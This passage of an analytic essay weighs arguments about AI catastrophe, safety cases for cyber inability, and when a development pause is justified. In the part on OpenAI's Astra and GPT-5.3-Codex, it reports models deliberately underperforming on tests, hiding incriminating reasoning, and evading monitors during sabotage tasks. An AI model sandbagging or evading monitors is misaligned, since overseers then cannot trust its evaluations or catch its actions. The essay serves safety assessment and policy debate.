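| Human data and correction may produce acceptable goals | "Unaligned" itself | Open | Behaviour in tests that models can't recognise |
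| Other AI systems may help people resist | The step from intelligence to victory | Open | Trials of AI monitors against more capable models |
| Some people would survive | "Everyone dies" | Open for extinction, irrelevant to loss of control | Studies of particular routes to extinction |
| The argument needs a sudden jump in ability | The whole argument | Refuted | None needed |
| Practice on weaker systems may be enough | The step from one chance to failure | Open | Safety methods carried over between generations |

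Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the open objections leave the book's claim unsupported, and the claim that superintelligence built with current techniques would be safe is unsupported too.

### Which subclaim matters most

The assessor can use invented numbers to see which disagreement matters most. Suppose somebody has built a superintelligence with current techniques. The assessor thinks it 50% likely to be unaligned, 60% likely to overpower people if it is unaligned, and 70% likely, if both are true, that no earlier failure would have led people to stop in time. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%. The table shows how this probability changes if she changes one estimate and leaves the others alone.

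| Subclaim | Low estimate | High estimate | Catastrophe at low | Catastrophe at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 10% | 90% | 4.2% | 37.8% |
| Overpowers, if unaligned | 30% | 90% | 10.5% | 31.5% |
| Irreversible, if both | 50% | 95% | 15% | 28.5% |

"Unaligned" changes the result most because it has the widest range, which reflects how little anyone knows about the goals of future systems. It also affects "overpowers", because if alignment is easy, people will probably have trustworthy AI to defend them, which lowers the chance of being overpowered. The result is about 2% with 10% for "unaligned" and 30% for "overpowers", and about 57% with 90% for both.

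Time could matter nearly as much. One commenter on *The Problem*, another statement of MIRI's extinction argument, thinks that three years of working with AI near human level would make a takeover look about three times less likely. An assessor who agreed, and hadn't already allowed for such a period, would lower her estimate from 21% to 7%.

For a forecast, she also has to include "reachable". If she puts it at 80%, her probability for this route to catastrophe is about 17%. To reach Yudkowsky's 99.5% by this argument, the four subclaims would have to average about 99.9%. He could reply that the subclaims share a cause, since people who don't understand AI will fail at every stage. That would justify high probabilities for the later stages given that the AI is unaligned, but "unaligned" would still have to be almost certain by itself.

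### From the risk to the treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which no country would develop superintelligence or allow work that materially advances towards it. Collier reports that they would also ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Barrett and colleagues point out that the case for the treaty needs two claims besides the risk claim: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that countries must enact it now. They find that the book argues for both far less fully than for the risk claim.

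The philosopher William MacAskill disputes the first of these in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little. He has also warned that a badly implemented ban could stop the leading developers while others catch up, leaving more competitors in the race if development resumed. Defenders of the book say smaller measures would be insufficient, but MacAskill answers that nobody has shown this, particularly if AI can help with the research. Another commenter asks how his measures would add up to a delay of several decades, which also remains unresolved in the exchange.

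Collier says that mainstream safety organisations expect the chip limits to be unworkable and to "tank the global economy". *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes the supplement's reply that these chips cost about $30,000 each and mostly run in data centres, and that people could keep using existing AI tools. This reply answers the fear of economic collapse, but a ban would still deprive people of the benefits of later models and leave some dangers in place. Barrett and colleagues note that the book's framing ignores catastrophes caused by weaker systems, for instance through misuse.

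Yudkowsky and Soares argue for acting now on the grounds that people can't make good use of a warning unless they have prepared for it. Their evidence is that the Covid pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although few scientists do such work. This is a good reason not to count on a disaster to make governments act. But it also makes the treaty look less achievable, since a ban on a hugely profitable technology would be harder to agree on than a ban on this research.

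The Covid example also supports preparing now better than it supports halting now. Governments could set up chip monitoring and draft a treaty that takes effect when AI systems show certain abilities. Wildeford lists something similar as Yudkowsky and Soares's minimum request, which they consider insufficient. Whether it would be enough depends on the "irreversible" part of the argument, because the treaty would take effect too late if the first clear sign of danger came after people had lost control.

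Someone can also support the treaty without sharing the book's near-certainty. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in an exchange quoted under the same reply to MacAskill, says that decisions depend mainly on much weaker claims, and that the book emphasises a stronger claim it fails to justify. A person who puts the risk at 20% might support the treaty as a precaution, while another who puts it at 95% might oppose it because she expects some countries to cheat.

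## A worked case for safety: the claim that a model cannot add to cyber harm

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives developers a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add to the harm from cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as claiming that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans and colleagues chose this type because it is the simplest and best understood argument that a system won't do something. They offered the template as a proof of concept and did not fill it in for a real model.

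### The claim and its side-claims

The top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the model would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks, meaning attacks unlike any seen before. Together the sub-claims cover every attack, since an attack is either conventional or novel.

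Goemans and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" with a number, because they think nobody can yet measure these risks reliably enough to compare them with a threshold. Two readers could therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the claim. An assessor should ask the developer what level of risk it would count as unacceptable, for example a 1% chance of more than $1 billion in damage.

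For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a type of attack and a target. It then tests the model on puzzles that require similar skills and compares its scores with those of people at different skill levels. In the template's example, the model counts as no help if someone with no technical expertise still performs worse than a cybersecurity apprentice when using it. Inferring the sub-claim from these scores requires three side-claims.

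| Side-claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The list of risks is complete | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| The tests stand in for real attackers | Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly, or total scores may hide a dangerous ability |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Attackers may have better tools or private data, or the model may underperform on purpose |

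Goemans and colleagues shorten the search for risks by testing the easiest scenarios, because a model that fails those is unlikely to manage harder ones. That inference is reasonable about people, who usually learn easy skills before hard ones, but riskier about AI models, whose abilities are uneven.

The comparison by skill level also misses the volume of attacks. A criminal who can attack a hundred times as many victims is more dangerous, even if he is no more skilled. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a broader measure, which might also cover AI systems that act without a human attacker. Until a developer has such a measure, the sub-claim about conventional attacks is unsupported, however badly the model scores.

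Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for these the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. These measures concern what people would do after the model had helped with such an attack, so they can't show that the model is unable to help. At best, they support the weaker claim that the developer would limit the damage. If anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the measures don't support even that claim, because the developer can't take back the copies.

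### A panel of fifty language models

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, to this template. The six researchers, from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, first added side-claims to make the steps deductive, then looked for defeaters, and then tried to calculate confidence in the claim. They lacked the access and time to consult human experts for the probabilities they needed, so they used 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini.

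They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They used the Delphi method, as the MIT study had with human experts, and stopped when the estimates were close enough or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least. On 100 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's human forecasters.

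The researchers then asked how likely each of the template's defeaters was to be sustained:

| Defeater | Panel's probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' data may be better than the testers' | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Total scores may miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Testers may choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% |
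| Developers can't see every way others improve a model | 62% |
| The model may scheme and defeat attempts to train out its full ability | 19% |

One defeater has a 73% probability of being sustained, so the chance that at least one of the eight will be sustained can't be lower than 73%, however they are related. If they were independent, the chance that all eight would fail would be about 1 in 3,700. These figures describe the template, and the researchers expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters in a finished safety case.

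The figures deserve little weight in any case. They varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points across ten runs, and the researchers count this reproducibility in the method's favour. But 50 copies of one model are far from 50 independent experts. Several defeaters also contain the word "may". It is almost certain that serious attacks *may* stay undisclosed, but we can't learn from the panel's 69% how many do, or whether any of them would change the conclusion.

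### Why seven parts need 99.3% each

The researchers calculated confidence for a small part of the argument about novel attacks, using details they made up for illustration. The main claim is that people would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and the developer takes the model offline within one more. Each sub-claim depends on a piece of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. With a further side-claim that the three stages follow one another without delay, this part of the argument has seven components.

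The researchers gave the three pieces of evidence illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, the side-claims about them 80%, 90% and 70%, and the side-claim about delay 80%. The product is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. The doubts add up to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the sum of doubts guarantees no confidence at all.

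They then asked how high the confidence in each component would have to be for the fragment to reach 95%, if all seven were equal. By the product,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

and by the sum of doubts,

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

Both calculations give about 99.3%. They nearly agree because small doubts rarely coincide, so multiplying the confidences gives almost the same result as subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100%. The study lists independence as an assumption of both, but only the multiplication requires it.

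A complete safety case would be much larger. If it had 70 components instead of seven, each would need about 99.93% confidence. Nobody could honestly be that confident that executives will switch off a profitable model within a day. The researchers conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that such calculations are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe. Practitioners are even warier of numerical confidence methods. In an earlier interview study that the researchers cite, 13 of 19 viewed them negatively and only one viewed them positively.

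### Arguments with a better structure

The 99.3% result assumes that every component of the argument must hold. But the seven-day claim can be true even if one of its sub-claims is false. For example, if monitoring took three days but the revision took only two, the model would still be offline by the sixth day. Multiplying confidence in the sub-claims therefore understates confidence in the main claim. The same staff and budget may also support all three stages, in which case success at one makes success at the others more likely.

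A developer can also support one claim in several ways. The researchers suggest it could learn of new attacks from both criminals' online discussions and intelligence shared by companies' security teams. If each source justified 60% confidence and they were likely to fail independently, together they would justify 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. The product for the whole fragment would rise from 17% to about 24%. The increase is small because six other components are still in doubt, so the developer would need backup for those too. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method, published after this study, has separate rules for sub-claims that overlap or back each other up.

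A developer could instead put the probability inside the claim, arguing that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most, say, 2%. This claim is weaker than "no unacceptable risk" in its strictest sense, so the same evidence supports it better. It also gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

### Which doubts to investigate first

A safety team can't investigate every defeater at once. The Arcadia researchers would start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest by a score:

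score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

The probability is the chance that the defeater will be sustained, and the impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted it. Effort is the team's own estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a team with little money can use the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to count effort more heavily.

In the worked case, each defeater's score is its probability plus its impact, divided by its effort, with all the weights set to 1. One defeater is that past attacks of new types went undetected for many weeks. Its score is (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38. The other is that decision-makers under pressure would not follow the shutdown procedure. Its score is (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85, so the team should investigate detection first.

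Impact hardly affects these scores because it is so much smaller than probability, and the researchers recommend trying other weights. The formula also mixes two aims. A team that wants to find a fatal flaw quickly should look for defeaters that are likely to be sustained and take little effort to investigate. If the team instead wants to raise its confidence, it gains only by *refuting* the defeater, so it should multiply the impact by the chance of refutation and divide by the effort. That gives 0.25 × 0.08/0.6 = 0.033 for detection and 0.35 × 0.03/0.8 = 0.013 for shutdown. Both formulas rank these two defeaters in the same order, but the rankings could easily differ for a serious defeater that is almost certainly true.

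### How an inability argument expires

The conclusion of an inability argument can stop being true even if no one made a mistake. A developer may train a stronger model, users may find better tools for an old one, or attackers may learn to use it in ways the testers didn't consider. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system, which for an inability argument means repeating the tests.

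Even a model's name may not identify which version people tested. Epoch AI found that some early results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came from an internal version about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was much stronger, but many of the tests were too easy to show the difference. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it has built progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep up with improving models.

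The developer can estimate in advance when its argument will stop holding. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Suppose the doubling time is four months and the developer's best model can do tasks a quarter as long as those it considers dangerous. At that rate, its models would reach the dangerous length after two doublings, or eight months, so it should plan to have safeguards ready well before then.

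Many developers' policies already allow for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how member companies set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI has two such thresholds for cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

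In December 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) stated that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High, but predicted that OpenAI's models soon would. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) stated that the company could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical for a model called Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) settled the question 25 days later.

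| Date | Model | OpenAI's conclusion | Status of the inability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Does not reach High | Supported for High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cannot rule out High | Unsupported for High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, in development | Cannot rule out Critical | Unsupported for Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Meets Critical | False for Critical |

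These claims were weaker than the one in the template, because a model could fall far short of the High threshold and still help a beginner perform like an apprentice. GPT-5.2-Codex had OpenAI's best results yet on professional-level security puzzles, so the template's claim had probably stopped being true of OpenAI's models before December 2025.

The claim about High may also have lapsed partly because of small differences in scores. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough, but on OpenAI's test of consistency that model scored 87% and its successor 90%. The gap was much larger on simulated networks, where GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 53% of scenarios and its successor in 80%.

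### What has replaced it

No developer could now credibly argue that the strongest models cannot add to serious cyber harm. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards would be unnecessary if the model could not do such work. Anthropic later described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. Developers can still argue inability for weaker models and for some other dangers. In February, for example, OpenAI ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to improve AI systems.

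For cyber harm, developers now argue mainly that their safeguards work. OpenAI's argument for Astra covers both people misusing the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors what users do, and limits access to the most advanced abilities. To prevent unauthorised actions, it trains the model to stay within its instructions and uses monitors that can stop it. Goemans and colleagues would call the parts about safeguards a control argument and the part about the model's own behaviour a trustworthiness argument.

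Some evidence supports each part. In a set of attempts to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In simulated tests that tempted the models to attack systems outside their task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

A refusal rate of 91.5% would be poor protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). However, the 91.5% was measured on attempts chosen to be difficult, and other safeguards may catch a persistent user. The argument therefore needs evidence about how the safeguards work together. It also needs the side-claim that nobody steals the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without OpenAI's monitors. The template's claim needed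 neither, because it was about what the model could do with every safeguard removed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a serious doubt about monitoring. Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The results weaken the evidence from monitors that flag nothing, but they don't show that Astra evades monitors unprompted. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

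The same finding weakens future inability arguments, because a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model may have underperformed strategically. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did so on questions about subjects such as biology.

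### Compared with the argument for catastrophe

The cyber argument has much more direct evidence than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Testers can give a model the relevant tasks, compare it with people, and repeat the tests on its successor. Yudkowsky and Soares argue about a superintelligence nobody has built, so they rely more on untested theory, especially about the goals that training produces.

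The difference is smaller for the part of the template about novel attacks, because there too people have to predict something they have never seen. The researchers who assessed that part had to make up a theory connecting the damage from past attacks to the damage from future ones. The cyber argument is easier to support mostly because it claims less. It covers one kind of harm from one model, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not rule out catastrophe by other routes.

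If the safety argument fails, that doesn't prove the model is dangerous. OpenAI considered success on all three of its cyber tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because severe attacks in the past had required all three of the skills tested. A model that failed one test probably couldn't carry out such an attack, provided future attacks need the same skills, but a model that passed all three might not be able to either. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, yet it solved none of the longer planning challenges in a separate set from the outside security company Irregular.

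Failing one of these tests can be stronger evidence about a model's ability than passing all three. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor thinks it 20% likely that a model has the dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass all three tests 95% of the time, and models without it do so 30% of the time. If the model fails any test, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.7, and the probability that it has the ability falls to about 2%. If it passes them all, the ratio is 0.95/0.3, and the probability rises to about 44%. The assessor can then no longer rely on the inability argument, even though the model is still more likely than not to lack the ability.

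OpenAI's later finding about Astra was different because it rested on direct evidence of a dangerous ability. Experts watched the model find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. An argument for catastrophe would still have to show that somebody, or the model itself, will use such an ability on a vast scale and that defenders will fail to stop it.

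## How much confidence a decision needs

An assessor who thinks it 44% likely that a model has a dangerous ability believes, on balance, that it doesn't. She may still be right to oppose releasing the model, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Unlike her belief, her decision should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on the evidence.

### A threshold for action

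Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, so the expected loss falls from pL to p(1 − r)L, a saving of prL. The measure is worth taking if it saves more than it costs:

prL > C, so p > C/(rL)

For example, suppose governments are considering a one-year worldwide halt to training the largest AI models. The numbers here are invented. The halt would waste $2 trillion of investment. It would remove 5% of the risk, because researchers would use the year to find better ways of controlling AI. The loss from a catastrophe would be $10,000 trillion, or $1.25 million for each of eight billion people. The threshold is then 2/(0.05 × 10,000) = 0.4%.

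This leaves out the benefits AI would have brought during the delay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions faster scientific discovery, new treatments and better defence against cyberattacks. If a one-year delay in such benefits costs people $8 trillion, C rises to $10 trillion and the threshold to 2%. At $1.25 million per life, $8 trillion is equivalent to 6.4 million deaths.

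A measure can also create new risk, for instance if developers cut corners to catch up after the pause. If it adds q to the probability of the same loss, the condition becomes

p > C/(rL) + q/r

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Delayed benefits are worth $48 trillion | 10% |
| The pause removes 1% of the risk | 10% |
| The pause removes 0.1% of the risk | 100% |
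| The loss is ten times as large | 0.2% |
| The loss is a tenth as large | 20% |
| The pause adds 0.1 percentage points of new risk | 4% |

People argue a lot about p, the probability of catastrophe, and much less about r, the share of that risk a measure would remove, which matters just as much. Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 5% should disagree about the pause if one thinks it would remove 5% of that risk and the other thinks it would remove 1%. A measure that removes only 0.1% of the risk would not be worth $10 trillion even if catastrophe were otherwise certain.

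An assessor's probability estimate only needs to be precise enough to fall on one side of the threshold. If her range is 3% to 20%, the pause in the original example is worth taking at every value in that range. If her range is 1% to 10%, she has a reason to look for more evidence, because the threshold falls inside the range.

### Standards and burdens of proof

Legal standards of proof also depend on which mistake is worse. In most civil cases, a wrong decision does about equal harm whichever side it favours, so the claimant wins if her case is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict when

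p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10, so p > 10/11, or about 91%

though courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt.

Aviation regulators are strict mainly about the claim that has to be supported, which is that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. Barrett and colleagues describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and this level. In medicine, a company has to show that a new drug works before selling it, and American regulators have traditionally asked for two trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each one, it will pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. But regulators can warn doctors about a drug already on sale after a cluster of bad reactions, long before anyone has proved that the drug caused them. Requiring strong evidence to approve something and much less to warn about it seems a sensible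 model for AI.

The burden of proof should depend on the claim. A developer that says a model is safe enough to release should have to support this, because it profits from the release and exposes other people to the risk. Someone who wants governments to ban a kind of AI should have to show that the ban would remove enough risk to outweigh its drawbacks. In a debate about whether a catastrophe will happen, anyone who asserts a probability should support it, whether it is 99% or zero. Godden and Walton's account of how burdens move between speakers applies within each dispute. But a burden shouldn't move from one claim to another, so a developer's failure to show that its model is safe doesn't prove that AI will cause human extinction.

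Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that placing the burden of proof on developers would work. Under the plan he criticises, a company could deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors under heavy pressure to fall back on unprincipled judgements and approve dangerous models. He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

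If auditors applied the standard honestly, a developer without a convincing case would have to stop, so the danger Westover describes comes more from weak auditors than from the burden itself. His point about braking is harder to answer, because thieves could steal a model or its algorithms before the company asks to deploy anything. So developers would need to make their case both before training a model and before releasing it.

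### Waiting for evidence

Waiting for more evidence is most valuable before a choice that nobody can undo. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't, so releasing it now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Another test would cost 1 in lost time, catch 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Waiting for the result, and releasing the model only if it passes, is worth

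0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 6.55

so the developer should wait. If it could withdraw a bad model fast enough to limit the loss to 10, immediate release would be worth 9 and waiting only 7.45.

A government that waits for evidence before restricting AI may be making an irreversible choice, because the evidence might arrive too late to use. People disagree about whether a pause would be irreversible too. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last an extremely long time, because if AI is so valuable, nobody will forget about it. She considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

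The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably end the surge of investment on which AI progress depends, leaving only the slow fall in the price of computing to drive progress. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a milder objection to a pause, that developers might have to resume from a worse position.

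A collapse in investment would make a restart slow, but cheaper computing would make it easier every year, so a slow restart is very different from never building superintelligence. Grace may still be too confident, since nuclear power stagnated for decades in several countries although people knew its benefits. An assessor could allow for this by multiplying the loss from a long accidental delay by the delay's probability and adding the result to C.

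### Bad consequences, slippery slopes and precaution

Three argumentation schemes are common in debates about what to do. The critical questions correspond closely to the terms in the threshold formula.

| Scheme | Form | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad consequences | If people do A, something bad will probably follow, so they should not do A | How likely is the bad result? What good would A do? What would follow from not doing A? |
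| Slippery slope | A leads to B, B leads to C, and so on until people can't avoid a disaster, so they should not do A | What drives each step? Which step is weakest? Where could people still stop? |
| Precaution | A might cause serious or irreversible harm, so people should restrict A before anyone proves the harm | How plausible is the harm? How much of it would the restriction prevent? Could the restriction do comparable harm? |

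A slippery slope argument depends on every step happening. If there are four steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it, the disaster is only about 24% likely. That might still be enough to justify avoiding the initial action, but the arguer shouldn't call the disaster inevitable.

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't settle what to do. The strong form forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids every option, including the precaution itself, because every option carries some risk.

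### "Pause to be safe"

The argument for pausing AI "to be safe" is precautionary. The harm is plausible enough to take seriously, since broad groups of experts put its probability at a few percent. The argument is weaker on how much harm a pause would prevent, because a pause by itself only postpones the danger. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to measure its risks and from progress in making it safe. A pause restrains development, but it lowers the long-run risk only if people use the time to get better at measuring risks and making AI safe, or to reach an agreement.

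*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China still seemed determined to race, the group would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

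This is a much better argument than "pause to be safe" because it gives the pause a purpose and an end point. The argument still depends on whether a unilateral pause would make China more willing to negotiate, which an assessor should record as an open question.

### "A pause would let a rival win"

Opponents of a pause often argue that if the United States stops, China will catch up and build superintelligence first, which would be worse for everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also wants to slow down.

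The argument's weakest step depends on how long the pause lasts. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would leave most of that lead intact, while a unilateral three-year pause would probably use it up. The argument also gives no reason to oppose a pause that China joins and that both sides can verify.

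Even a unilateral US slowdown might hold China back somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. But Chinese companies also do their own research, so the slowdown would probably affect them less than American companies.

The argument's last step assumes the rival would control what it built. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first may lose as much as everyone else. Someone who fears a rival's victory more than a loss of control therefore needs to think control is fairly likely to succeed.

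The pause example shows how large the effect on the rival would have to be. If the risk is 10%, the pause saves 0.1 × 0.05 × 10,000 = $50 trillion and costs $10 trillion. It stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of an equally bad outcome by more than 0.4 percentage points, or the chance of an outcome a tenth as bad by more than 4 points. These increases are small enough that nobody should dismiss the argument, but anyone who relies on it should estimate how much the pause would raise those chances.

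### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The threshold C/(rL) falls as the loss L grows. If L includes trillions of people who might live in the future, the threshold is close to zero, and almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile to prevent an almost impossible disaster. Bostrom illustrates the problem with an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the trade look good.

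One reply is to cap L. If the cap is $10,000 trillion, removing a one-in-ten-billion chance of the loss is worth at most $1 million. But a cap implies that saving more people beyond it adds no value. Another reply is to ignore probabilities below a cutoff, such as one in a billion. But then someone can dismiss a serious risk by dividing it into many smaller risks that each fall below the cutoff.

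A better reply may be to ask where the tiny probability came from. When the chances are around one in a trillion, nobody has evidence that a policy is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. If the evidence favours neither, there is no reason to count only the chance of preventing it. This reply fails when good evidence supports the tiny probability, as with some asteroid impacts, but those cases are much less troubling.

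The usual estimates of the risk from AI are a few percent, which is too high for this problem to be a reason to ignore them. The problem does apply to the argument that a small donation or a minor regulation is justified simply because the stakes are so high. Anyone making that argument still has to show that the measure would reduce the risk by an amount somebody can estimate. The problem also applies when someone answers a sceptic's estimate of 0.0001% only by describing a larger disaster, because the size of a loss is not evidence that it is more likely.

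### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using such estimates in policy at all. They say a forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, applying a well-tested theory, or relying on judgement. AI catastrophe has no suitable past events and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. But a record of forecasting ordinary events can't show that someone is good at judging very rare ones. They add that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

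They are right that a bare number from a survey is a poor reason for a law. But a government that rejects the pause in the example and accepts the other numbers is acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. The threshold also explains why their preferred policies are attractive. Suppose that rules for reporting accidents cost $1 billion and remove 0.1% of the risk. They are worth having if the risk exceeds 0.01%, and almost everyone who has given an estimate would accept that it does. A costly measure is harder to justify, so a government considering one has to argue about the probability.

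The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on limited evidence, they may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared when a danger appears, particularly if AI improves suddenly.

The dilemma is real, but governments have options between acting fully and waiting. They can pass rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory testing, and agree in advance on stricter measures that take effect when a model shows a certain ability. Westover's objection about braking applies here too, so the trigger has to come well before the danger.

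Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence favours inaction. They note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, and regulators may lack it because nobody required the companies to collect or share it. The paper sets out 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks.

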